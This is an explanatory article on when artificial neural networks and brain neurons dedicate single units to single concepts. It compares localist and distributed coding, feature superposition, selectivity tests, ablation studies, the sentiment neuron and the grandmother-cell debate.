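# When neural networks give a concept its own unit: the effects of architecture, training objective and task

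## Units, concepts and the two kinds of code

A neural network, whether in a brain or in a computer, consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. A unit is a single neuron in a brain or a single element of an internal layer in an artificial network, and it has one activation value at a time. A concept is any property of the input or the situation that a network might represent, such as a letter, a face, or the fact that the current text is inside a quotation. When researchers present a network with many inputs and record from single units, they find that some units respond to one concept and almost nothing else. Most units respond to a mixture of concepts, so the activity of one such unit is not enough to tell which of them is present.

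Researchers have long asked why a network ends up with one arrangement rather than the other. Neuroscientists were arguing about single cells and cell populations by the middle of the twentieth century, and psychologists took up the argument in the 1980s with artificial networks. The question has returned with large language models. Some image-recognition networks have many units with one clear meaning, but such units seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network whose units each stood for one thing would be much easier to inspect.

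### The parts of a network

An artificial network arranges its units in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layer in between is a hidden layer. A hidden unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a connection weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0,x)$, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU unit can output exactly zero, which a sigmoid unit cannot. Training usually starts from small random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the error at the output. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to that error.

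At each step, the units of a recurrent layer receive the new input together with the layer's own activations from the previous step, which lets the layer carry earlier items of a sequence forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each successive layer reads this list and adds a result to it. Some of those layers are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are ordinary hidden layers. They take in the residual stream, apply an activation function at each unit, and write a weighted sum back. In a language model, "neurons" usually refers to the hidden units of the MLPs.

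Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018) point out in *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns through STDP* that the output layer differs from the hidden layers because the designer specifies what its units represent. A typical classifier has exactly one output unit per category, and training forces each of these units to respond most strongly to its own category. The hidden layers can use any code that produces the right answers, so the evidence that matters comes from them.

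### Localist and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the definitions that later writers still quote. In a local scheme, the network has one unit for each entity. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A localist code is made of dedicated units, each of which stands for one concept, so an observer can interpret a unit's activation without looking at any other unit.

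Masquelier and Kheradpisheh stress that localist and distributed codes differ in how many stimuli a given unit responds to, not in how many units respond to a given stimulus. Fifty units that all respond only to the letter Q are a localist code for Q. A code can also be localist when many units work in parallel. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, describes a classic model of reading that has labelled units for letter features, letters and whole words, and is localist even though all its letter units work in parallel. Roy favours localist coding but acknowledges that distributed codes have greater capacity. With one unit per concept, $n$ on/off units can hold $n$ concepts, but in combination they can hold $2^n$ different patterns, which for ten units means 1,024 patterns instead of 10 concepts.

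Földiák (2009) gives a made-up example in *Neural coding* that helps distinguish the terms. Martin (2021) reproduces it in the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. Each of ten stimuli activates some of ten units. A 1 marks an active unit, and a dot marks a silent one.

| Stimulus | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 | u7 | u8 | u9 | u10 | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
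| 1 | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 2 |
| 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | · | 2 |
| 3 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | 2 |
| 4 | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | 2 |
| 7 | · | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | 2 |
| 8 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | 1 | · | 2 |
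| 9 | 1 | · | 1 | · | 1 | 1 | · | · | · | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | 2 |
| Stimuli per unit | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | |

The rows show activation sparsity, which is how few units are active for one input. The columns show selectivity, which is how narrowly one unit responds across inputs. Stimulus 4 has the sparsest possible code because it activates only one unit, u5. But u5 also responds to stimuli 1, 5 and 9, so its activity alone can't identify which of the four was shown. Stimulus 3 activates two units, u4 and u7, which respond to nothing else, so either one is enough to identify it.

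A unit can be silent for most stimuli and still help represent several concepts. Unit u6, for example, responds to only two of the ten stimuli, 7 and 9. An experimenter who tested only stimuli 1 to 8 would see it respond to stimulus 7 alone and mistake it for a dedicated unit.

Averaged over the whole table, sparsity and selectivity must agree, since both are calculated from the same 24 ones in a hundred cells. This may be partly why people confuse them. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, attribute several conceptual confusions to this mistake and describe how the two can differ. A code is sparse and distributed if few neurons fire for an input but each also fires for many others. If many redundant neurons fire for only one input, the code is selective without being sparse.

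### Concepts as directions

A concept can also be represented by a direction, rather than by its own unit or a scattered pattern, and much of the recent work on language models depends on this idea. The activations of a layer with $m$ units are $m$ numbers, which together fix a point in an $m$-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues think of a concept as a direction in that space. When the concept is present with strength $a$, the layer's activations move a distance $a$ along that direction, and when several concepts are present, the movements add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

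A dedicated unit is the special case in which the direction runs along one unit's axis. It need not. Suppose two units encode two concepts, A with strength $a$ along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and B with strength $b$ along (−0.6, 0.8). The two directions are at right angles. The activations are

$$u_1 = 0.8a - 0.6b, \qquad u_2 = 0.6a + 0.8b.$$

Both units respond to both concepts, so neither stands for a single concept. The weighted sum $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$ equals $a$ exactly, whatever $b$ is, so the layer encodes A without error even though it has no unit for it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show more generally that a rotation can turn units that each respond to one concept into polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts, while the concept directions stay at right angles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning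 textbook, explains that the axes are determined by the architecture and the directions by training, so the two need not match.

Dedicated units therefore need something that favours the axes, and an activation function can do this. In the example, if B is present alone with strength 1, the activations are −0.6 and 0.8. A ReLU changes the −0.6 to 0, and the weighted sum for A becomes 0.48 when it should be 0. If A and B each had their own unit, the ReLU would not cause this error. Such a layer has privileged axes, meaning that the architecture or the training treats the unit axes differently from other directions. According to Elhage and colleagues, the MLP units of a transformer have privileged axes but the residual stream does not, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the residual stream, undo it in the weights that read from it, and have the same network as before.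 They add that privileged axes only make concepts more likely to line up with units; often the concepts do not.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

One reason for the failure may be that the network has too few dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than $m$ concepts by letting their directions overlap, which is called feature superposition. For example, three concepts fit into two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees. When one concept is present alone with strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, and a ReLU removes this error. When two concepts are present together with strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if concepts are rarely active at the same time. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that a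 single decoder from a stated class can recover each concept to within a stated tolerance.

The superposition catastrophe is an older and different idea. Bowers and colleagues trace the phrase to the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, in 1986, and use it to mean that distributed patterns become ambiguous when several are active at once, because the separate patterns can't be recovered from the blend. In the table above, for example, stimuli 1 and 4 together activate u1 and u5, which is also the pattern for stimulus 1 alone. Stimulus 3 can be identified in any blend, because no other stimulus activates u4 or u7. Hinton and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the binding problem, for a network with one group of units for horizontal positions and another for vertical ones. Two dots at $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ activate the same four units as two dots at $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$.

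Feature superposition concerns how many concepts a layer stores in total, and it occurs even if only one of them is ever present at a time. The superposition catastrophe concerns how many items are active at once, and it can occur even in a layer with spare units. Having too many concepts for the available units is a reason for concepts to share units, but Bowers and colleagues argue that the need to keep simultaneous items apart is a reason for a network to develop dedicated units.

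Polysemantic units do not prove feature superposition, though people often treat them as proof. The units in the rotated example were polysemantic even though there were only two concepts for two units. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes trained networks with polysemantic units and fewer concepts than units. It explains that many more overlapping codes than non-overlapping ones perform the same computation, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one.

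### The dispute in psychology

Hinton and colleagues conceded in 1986 that local codes are easier to understand and to build by hand. They favoured distributed codes largely because they generalise. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably raise their estimate that gorillas do too. A distributed network does this without an added mechanism, because learning the new fact changes weights on units that the two apes share. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights on the shared units are corrected and the liking for onions becomes specific to chimpanzees. In a localist network, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit's, so the designer has to add a process for generalising, such as letting activation spread between related units.

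They also argued from efficiency. If each unit responds to any point within a radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, the accuracy with which $n$ units locate one point is proportional to $nr^{k-1}$, so units that respond more broadly give a more precise code. With six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. This works only when the features are rare. When many are crowded together, each unit covers several at once, and the pattern no longer distinguishes them.

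A small network learned to map 20 written words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, with 99.9% accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly on several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost a single word entirely. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests with a unit missing, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. Training produced this overlapping code even though the network had enough intermediate units to give each word its own.

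Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, answered that psychologists had undervalued localist models. He counted a model as localist if it contained localist representations, even if it also contained distributed ones. He proposed a general localist model with many of the properties credited to distributed models. A table in Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* seems to contradict this, since it gives local codes no generalisation and no fault tolerance (though very fast learning and an unlimited number of simultaneous items). But the table describes only the code, whereas Page was defending whole models, in which other parts can supply what the code lacks.

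His definition is also looser than the caricature of a cell that fires only for one's grandmother. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) restates it, calling a model localist for words if each familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. This allows several units for the same word, so losing one need not be disastrous, and a mild effect of damage does not by itself refute a localist code. The 1986 finding that losing one unit hurt several different words is stronger evidence against one.

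"Maximally" allows weaker responses to other things. Page's example is a unit for his great-aunt, which would respond strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. He wanted the definition to leave no room for "semi-localist" models, but Berkeley (2000), in *Some counter-examples to Page's notion of "localist"*, objected that its terms were too vague to draw a principled line. For a single unit, it seems better to treat dedication to one thing as a matter of degree. If the great-aunt unit reaches 1.0 for her and 0.8 for the grandmother, a response of 0.8 could be to the grandmother or to a poor photograph of the great-aunt. If the unit reaches only 0.1 for anyone else, there is little doubt that 0.8 means the great-aunt. How dedicated a unit is depends on the gap between its highest response and the next highest, which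 is roughly what some selectivity scores measure.

### What might decide between the codes

Plaut and McClelland's (2000) reply to Page, *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, did the most to turn this into an experimental question. They objected to modellers deciding in advance that units correspond to meaningful things, and wanted learning to discover whatever representations solve the task. Page accepts that backpropagation does not typically produce localist hidden units for words. If some networks nevertheless learn them, something about those networks or their tasks must be responsible.

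Researchers have proposed many possible reasons why a network might give a concept its own unit. One is recurrence, or more exactly the need to hold several items in a recurrent layer at once without a superposition catastrophe. The task may matter, through how regularly inputs map to outputs, through noise, and through the format of the answer, in particular a one-hot output, where exactly one output unit should be on. The number of concepts relative to the number of units may also matter, as may concept rarity, meaning how seldom each concept appears in the data. Activation functions, starting weights and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) could each favour aligning concepts with single units. A penalty on activity, analogous to the energy a neuron uses to fire, or weight decay, a penalty during training on the squared size of the weights, might favour one code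 over the other. Designers can also enforce sparsity by limiting how many units are active for an input or how many connections are nonzero. Because the output layer of a classifier is localist by design, the hidden layers nearest to it might become partly localist too. These causes are hard to vary one at a time. For instance, a larger vocabulary changes the task and also increases the number of concepts per unit.

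## How to test whether a unit is dedicated to a concept

Any claim about what makes a network develop dedicated units requires counting them, and the count depends heavily on the test. A unit falls short of being dedicated to a concept if it fails to respond when the concept is present or responds when the concept is absent. Tests weigh these two failures differently, so they often give different results for the same unit.

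### Six tests on the same activations

Suppose the concept is "this text contains a quotation". An experimenter records the activations of four units on eight short texts, half of which contain a quotation. The numbers are invented.

| Unit | Four texts with a quotation | Four texts without |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| X | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Y | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
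| Z | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

W is close to an ideal dedicated unit. X responds to only one of the four quotations. Y responds to everything, but slightly more strongly to quotations. Z responds to every quotation, but most strongly to a text that contains none.

**Bowers selectivity**, named after the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, is the weakest response to the concept minus the strongest response to anything else. For W it is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Martin sets negative scores, such as Z's, to zero. This is the strictest test, because a single stray response can reduce the score to zero.

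**Precision** is the share of a unit's strongest responses that are to inputs with the concept. Martin counts as many of the strongest responses as there are inputs with the concept, or all the nonzero responses if there are fewer of those. Three of Z's top four responses are to quotations, so its precision is 0.75. X has only one nonzero response, which is to a quotation, so its precision is 1.

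**Class-conditional mean activity** compares averages. If $\mu_C$ is the mean response to the concept and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ the mean response to everything else, the score is

$$\frac{\mu_C - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_C + \mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

For W this is (0.8 − 0.05)/(0.8 + 0.05) = 0.88.

**Maximum informedness** measures how well a cut-off on the unit's activation can separate concept inputs from other inputs. It is the share of concept inputs above the cut-off minus the share of other inputs above it, calculated at the cut-off where this difference is largest. With a cut-off just below 0.5, all of Z's quotations and one of the four other texts are above it, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

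**The one-unit probe** is a classifier that sees only one unit. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) pick the unit whose mean activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, train a logistic regression on it, and score it on held-out examples. With a single input, logistic regression amounts to choosing a cut-off. If half the examples contain the concept and the probe finds the best cut-off, its accuracy is therefore $(1+I)/2$, where $I$ is the maximum informedness. Herbst and colleagues instead report F1, which combines precision and the share of concept examples caught. F1 has a misleadingly high baseline, because a probe that always predicts the concept scores 0.67 on balanced examples.

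**Automated interpretation** starts from the unit and looks for a concept. One language model reads texts that activate the unit strongly and writes a label, such as "quotation". Another uses the label to predict which held-out texts will activate the unit. Suppose a unit counts as active when its activation exceeds its mean. If the score averages the accuracy on active and inactive texts, guessing gives 0.5.

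| Test | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers selectivity | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Class-conditional mean activity | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Maximum informedness | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| One-unit probe, accuracy (chance 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Automated interpretation (chance 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

By class-conditional mean activity, X is the best of the four units and Y is nearly worthless, but maximum informedness ranks Y above X. Y separates the texts perfectly, but by a margin of only 0.1, so a little noise would break the separation. Bowers selectivity is the only test here that measures this margin directly. X might do better on automated interpretation with a narrower label. If the one quotation it responds to is the only one that opens a paragraph, the label "quotation that opens a paragraph"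 would score 1.0.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Martin applied the first four tests to 9,547 hidden units from 78 small networks, which had learned to classify iris flowers, handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Bowers selectivity was zero for 70% of the units. This is a floor effect, in which a unit that narrowly fails the test gets the same score as one that carries no information.

The other three tests had ceiling effects. One unit in a digit network responded to a single image out of thousands. Like X, it scored a perfect 1.0 on precision and on class-conditional mean activity, but its maximum informedness was 0.0009. Two other units both had a maximum informedness of 1.0, although one had a Bowers selectivity of 0.93 and the other's was below 0.01. For one unit in a clothing network, each of the three tests gave a different preferred class.

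These differences make it hard to say how many dedicated units a network has. In the iris networks, 97% of units had a precision above 0.75, which has been used as a criterion for "object detectors". Bowers selectivity was above zero in 67% of units and above 0.5, a published criterion for "localist units", in 2%. Bowers and his colleagues have used thresholds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for localist units in different papers. Martin found no natural break in the scores at any of these values.

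The choice of test can also change which factors appear to affect selectivity. By Bowers selectivity and maximum informedness, smaller networks had more selective units than larger ones, while the other two tests showed no effect of size. Two other results held on all four tests, so they deserve more trust. ReLU units were more selective than sigmoid units in networks with one hidden layer, and in deeper networks the last hidden layer was more selective than the first. Martin considers maximum informedness the most reliable of the four tests and suggests adding Bowers selectivity to it, which would give a scale from 0 to 2 without the worst of either measure's problems.

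### Supposed object detectors in image networks

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that networks trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms, develop units that detect objects. The test measured a form of precision. People looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most, and the unit counted as a detector if more than 75% of those images had something in common, such as a lamp.

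Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked for units dedicated to one category in AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the roughly 720,000 photographs that it classified correctly. Judged by its 60 strongest responses, one hidden unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, since 59 of them were to monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. A stricter version of the test measures what share of a category's images activate a unit more strongly than any image outside the category. The best unit they examined scored 8%.

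Class-conditional mean activity was also misleading. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 sampled units scored above 0.9, but the average unit there scored 0.85 for its best category and 0.83 for its second best. One would expect a larger gap if the units were dedicated to one category.

Even maximum informedness can make a unit look more selective than it is when the concept is rare. The highest score in the network was 0.91, for another butterfly unit. If all 1,241 monarchs exceed that unit's cut-off, so do 9% of the other photographs, or about 65,000 images. An image above the cut-off is then about eleven times more likely to show a monarch than one picked at random, but 98% of the images above the cut-off still show something else. For every unit that Gale and colleagues examined, at least 96% of the images above the best cut-off belonged to other categories. A one-unit probe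 trained on balanced examples hides this problem, because half of its examples contain the concept.

This check on AlexNet compared units with the network's output categories, so it could miss a unit dedicated to something nobody had labelled, such as a wing pattern that monarchs often show. Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit probably responds to some unknown feature like this. They also examined units that an earlier method had labelled as bus detectors in two newer networks, including units from networks trained on scenes, which had no "bus" output category. For each of these units, buses made up at most 58% of the 100 images that activated it most. The study is therefore good evidence against units dedicated to familiar object categories in these networks, but much weaker evidence against dedicated units in general.

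### Counting a word as two concepts

Choosing the wrong concept can also make a unit look polysemantic when it isn't. If a unit in a language model responds to "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers, a standard measure counts two unrelated concepts, but the unit may be dedicated to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, examined 407 words, each with more than one distinct meaning, in nine transformers. The same word used in two senses produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning, at every model size from 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

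Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to sentences containing words with several meanings. For the units flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a unit shared a word form and did not involve a genuinely different concept. This percentage applies only to words with several meanings, so it does not mean that 57% of polysemantic units are spurious. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged units lost the label, which they describe as a conservative lower bound. Most of the flagged units remained polysemantic.

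### Responding and mattering

All of these tests measure what a unit responds to, not whether the rest of the network needs it. To test that, researchers usually use ablation, in which they remove the unit or freeze its activation and see what the network can no longer do as well.

Removing a perfectly dedicated unit may not change a network's answers. Suppose a network has two copies of W, and an output unit averages their activations and classifies a text as a quotation when the average exceeds 0.3. With both copies intact, the average is at least 0.7 for quotations and at most 0.2 for other texts. If an experimenter sets one copy to zero, these bounds fall to 0.35 and 0.1, so the network still classifies every text correctly. The experimenter would have to remove both copies to see that the network depends on them.

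Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity, calculated from its class-conditional mean activity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for photographs in ten categories it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Martin's plausible explanation is that early units detect simple features that many categories need, and that there are fewer of these units, so each one matters more. The result doesn't seem to be due to the weakness of class-conditional mean activity as a measure, because Morcos and colleagues found much the same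 with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reveals about the class.

However, overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, because failing completely at one category in a network with 1,000 categories lowers it by only 0.1%. Martin describes a later ablation study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues in which removing a unit that responded to wheels lowered overall accuracy by 0.2% but accuracy on Model T Fords by 41%.

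Martin tested this idea on a small network that classified photographs into ten categories, ablating each unit in turn and recording the loss for each category. The largest loss for any single category closely tracked the overall loss, so a large value did not identify a specialised unit. Martin therefore calculated how much of the overall loss each category accounted for. Using both measures, very few units qualified as specialised. A unit's selectivity for a category weakly predicted the loss for that category, but the category it was most selective for was rarely the one with the largest loss, so labelling units by their preferred category would usually misidentify what they were for.

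Ablation has another limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so it can't reveal whether the network needed selective units to begin with. They changed the training objective instead:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}.$$

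A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units during training, and a positive $\alpha$ encourages them. Discouraging them raised accuracy by over 2% in one image network. In another, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. Encouraging selectivity, even slightly, lowered accuracy in every network tested.

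Leavitt and Morcos also used a selectivity score based on class-conditional mean activity, and the four invented units show the problems this can cause. Training for a high score may reward units like X, which are silent for nearly every input, and Martin suggests that this could be what impaired the networks. Training for a low score could produce units like Y, which still identify the concept perfectly despite high background activity. Leavitt and Morcos partly addressed this second problem by searching for highly selective weighted combinations of units, which would include combinations that subtract the background. They found that selectivity had fallen there too, which also suggests that the networks had not simply moved their class-selective responses to directions off the unit axes.

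Image classifiers do not seem to need units selective for their output categories, at least by the end of training. Such units may still help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

There is some evidence that selectivity predicts a unit's function in language models. Ait Hou and Hwa ablated groups of 142 units in GPT-2 that were selective for one sense of a word. For one set of senses, this raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) by 2.62 on sentences with the matching sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating units that responded equally to both senses changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on either kind of sentence. But for the opposite set of senses, the increase on matching sentences was only 0.55.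 And because the units were ablated in groups, the result doesn't show that any single unit mattered.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent language model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were positive. Among its 4,096 units, they found one whose activation separated positive from negative reviews with 92.3% accuracy, according to Martin's account. A classifier that used the full model reached 92.88%, so the other 4,095 units added almost nothing to the accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit's activation at 1, the model generated positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, the model generated negative ones.

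The model seems to have spread information about sentiment widely through the layer, although the evidence so far makes it look as though sentiment was stored in one place. In 2019, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest replicated the model, found a similar unit and removed it. Martin reports that performance hardly fell. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units, and these predicted sentiment better than the sentiment unit did alone. Leavitt and Morcos call the effects of the ablation "equivocal", but the result with random units is hard to explain unless the information was widely spread.

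The two studies are compatible. A unit can carry nearly all the information about a concept even when other units together carry the same information. Forcing that unit to an extreme value can change the output even if the network does not need it. For example, a researcher could use the sentiment unit to tell whether a review is positive, but deleting the unit would not remove the model's information about sentiment.

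## Selective cells in the brain and the explanations offered for them

Neuroscientists have found neurons that look dedicated to a single person or thing, and these cells are the main biological evidence for localist codes. They are harder to test than units in artificial networks. Alec Radford's team could test its sentiment unit on thousands of reviews, and other researchers could delete a similar unit to see what the model lost. Researchers recording from a living brain usually have a short session and about a hundred pictures, and they can't delete the cell afterwards.

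### From the hand cell to the Jennifer Aniston cell

In 1969 Charles Gross and two colleagues reported a neuron that responded selectively to images of hands in a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Bowers and colleagues recount that Gross was nervous about calling it a "hand cell" and later guessed that others had ignored the work for a decade because they did not believe it. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972), the team's larger study, covered 263 neurons in 17 macaques. Some stimuli were cardboard cut-outs that an experimenter moved by hand behind a screen, and the team added irregular and complex shapes as it learned what the cells responded to. A cell's preferred stimulus was therefore only the best of those the team tried.

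Later work made it less likely that such cells were responding to a simple edge or patch. Desimone and colleagues (1984) found neurons whose responses to hands or faces depended on the arrangement of many features and persisted when the size and position of the image changed. Booth and Rolls (1998) left ten plastic objects in monkeys' cages, then recorded how neurons responded to four views of each object. Most of the visual neurons responded to some views of some objects, but a small subset responded to every view of one or more objects.

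The best-known human recordings come from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobes of eight patients with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for long-term memory. In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they saw several views of whatever had produced a response, on average 89 pictures of 14 people or things. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

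The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons whose individual signals the team could not separate. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average, each of these responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different views of the same thing, usually a person. Eight responded both to a person or object and to its written name, but to no other name.

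One patient saw 87 pictures, and a neuron in the patient's hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It was nearly silent for most of the others. A cut-off on its response separated the seven photographs perfectly from the rest, giving a maximum informedness of 1. This score depends on how one defines the concept, because the neuron did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, and the analysis counted those as pictures of something else.

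### What a limited set of pictures can prove

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the neuron represented only Jennifer Aniston. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different people or things, and the team had tested only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise.

They were also suspicious of how quickly they had found effective pictures. If a patient knew 20,000 things and each neuron responded to exactly one of them, ninety random pictures of different things would include the right one for 0.45% of neurons, or four or five out of 993. The team found 132 responsive signals. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the pictures showed famous or personally familiar things, the later sessions repeated those that had worked, and many signals came from several neurons. The brain might also have many redundant cells for the things the patient knows best.

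Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this kind of reasoning into an estimate. Let $a$ be the fraction of all familiar things to which a neuron responds. If every value of $a$ is equally likely beforehand, a neuron that responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures gives the probability density

$$f(a) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

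For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1%, which would be 200 of the patient's 20,000 things. But the recording would look the same if the neuron responded only to the thing in that picture.

Pooling data from many neurons narrows the range of estimates, because dozens of neurons that all fail to respond to the same pictures provide more evidence than one. From 1,425 signals in 11 patients, Waydo and colleagues estimated that a neuron responds to 0.54% of objects on average. They assumed that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so the average neuron would respond to some 50 to 150 of them. A typical object would activate about five million of the region's roughly one billion neurons.

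These figures depend on several choices. A looser criterion for a response more than doubles the mean, to 1.2%. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons, because they may serve some other function, raises the original mean to 0.9%. But the true fraction could be lower, because electrodes miss cells that never fire and the patients saw unusually familiar things.

The model also assumes that all neurons share the same $a$, which seems doubtful. It predicts about 16 responsive signals in a typical session, but the actual average was about 8, although together these signals responded to nearly as many different pictures as predicted. Some neurons probably respond to many things and others to very few. If so, an average of 50 to 150 is a poor guide to the most selective cells.

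Sessions would have to be much longer to reliably find a neuron's other responses. If a neuron responds to 100 of 20,000 things and the experimenter has already found one of them, there is a 63% chance that it will respond to none of 93 other random pictures and so look like a dedicated cell. To have a 95% chance of finding a second picture that triggers a response, the experimenter would need to show about 600, which would take more than three hours at the pace of the 2005 sessions. If the neuron responds to only one other thing, the experimenter would need about 19,000.

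Recordings like these can therefore rule out broad tuning, but they cannot prove that a cell is dedicated to one concept. They also show that the human cells are unusually selective. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, used 68 pictures to test monkey neurons that responded mainly to faces. Waydo and colleagues quote a mean sparseness of about 33% for those neurons.

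### The grandmother-cell dispute

Gross defined a grandmother cell in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002) as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. There might be many such cells for one grandmother. Bowers defended a looser version in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). Like Page, he allowed the neuron to respond more weakly to similar things. He held that the brain identifies a familiar thing when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

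Bowers and Plaut and McClelland agree that some neurons are highly selective, but they disagree about whether this counts against connectionist psychology. Bowers thought it did, because he took dense coding, in which many units are active at once and each responds to unrelated things, to be a core claim of the approach. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, rejected that premise, holding that connectionist networks can learn sparse or dense codes, depending on the task. If so, selective neurons don't count against the approach, but a theory that allows any code explains them only if it also specifies which tasks produce them.

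Plaut and McClelland also questioned whether recordings are the right kind of evidence. Bowers had written that a neuron may respond to several things while coding for only one. Plaut and McClelland took this as a claim about where knowledge is stored. In the classic reading model with one unit per word, deleting the unit for "time" removes the model's knowledge that "time" is a word, even though other word units also become partly active when it reads "time". An electrode measures activity, which could be the same whether knowledge is stored in one neuron or across many.

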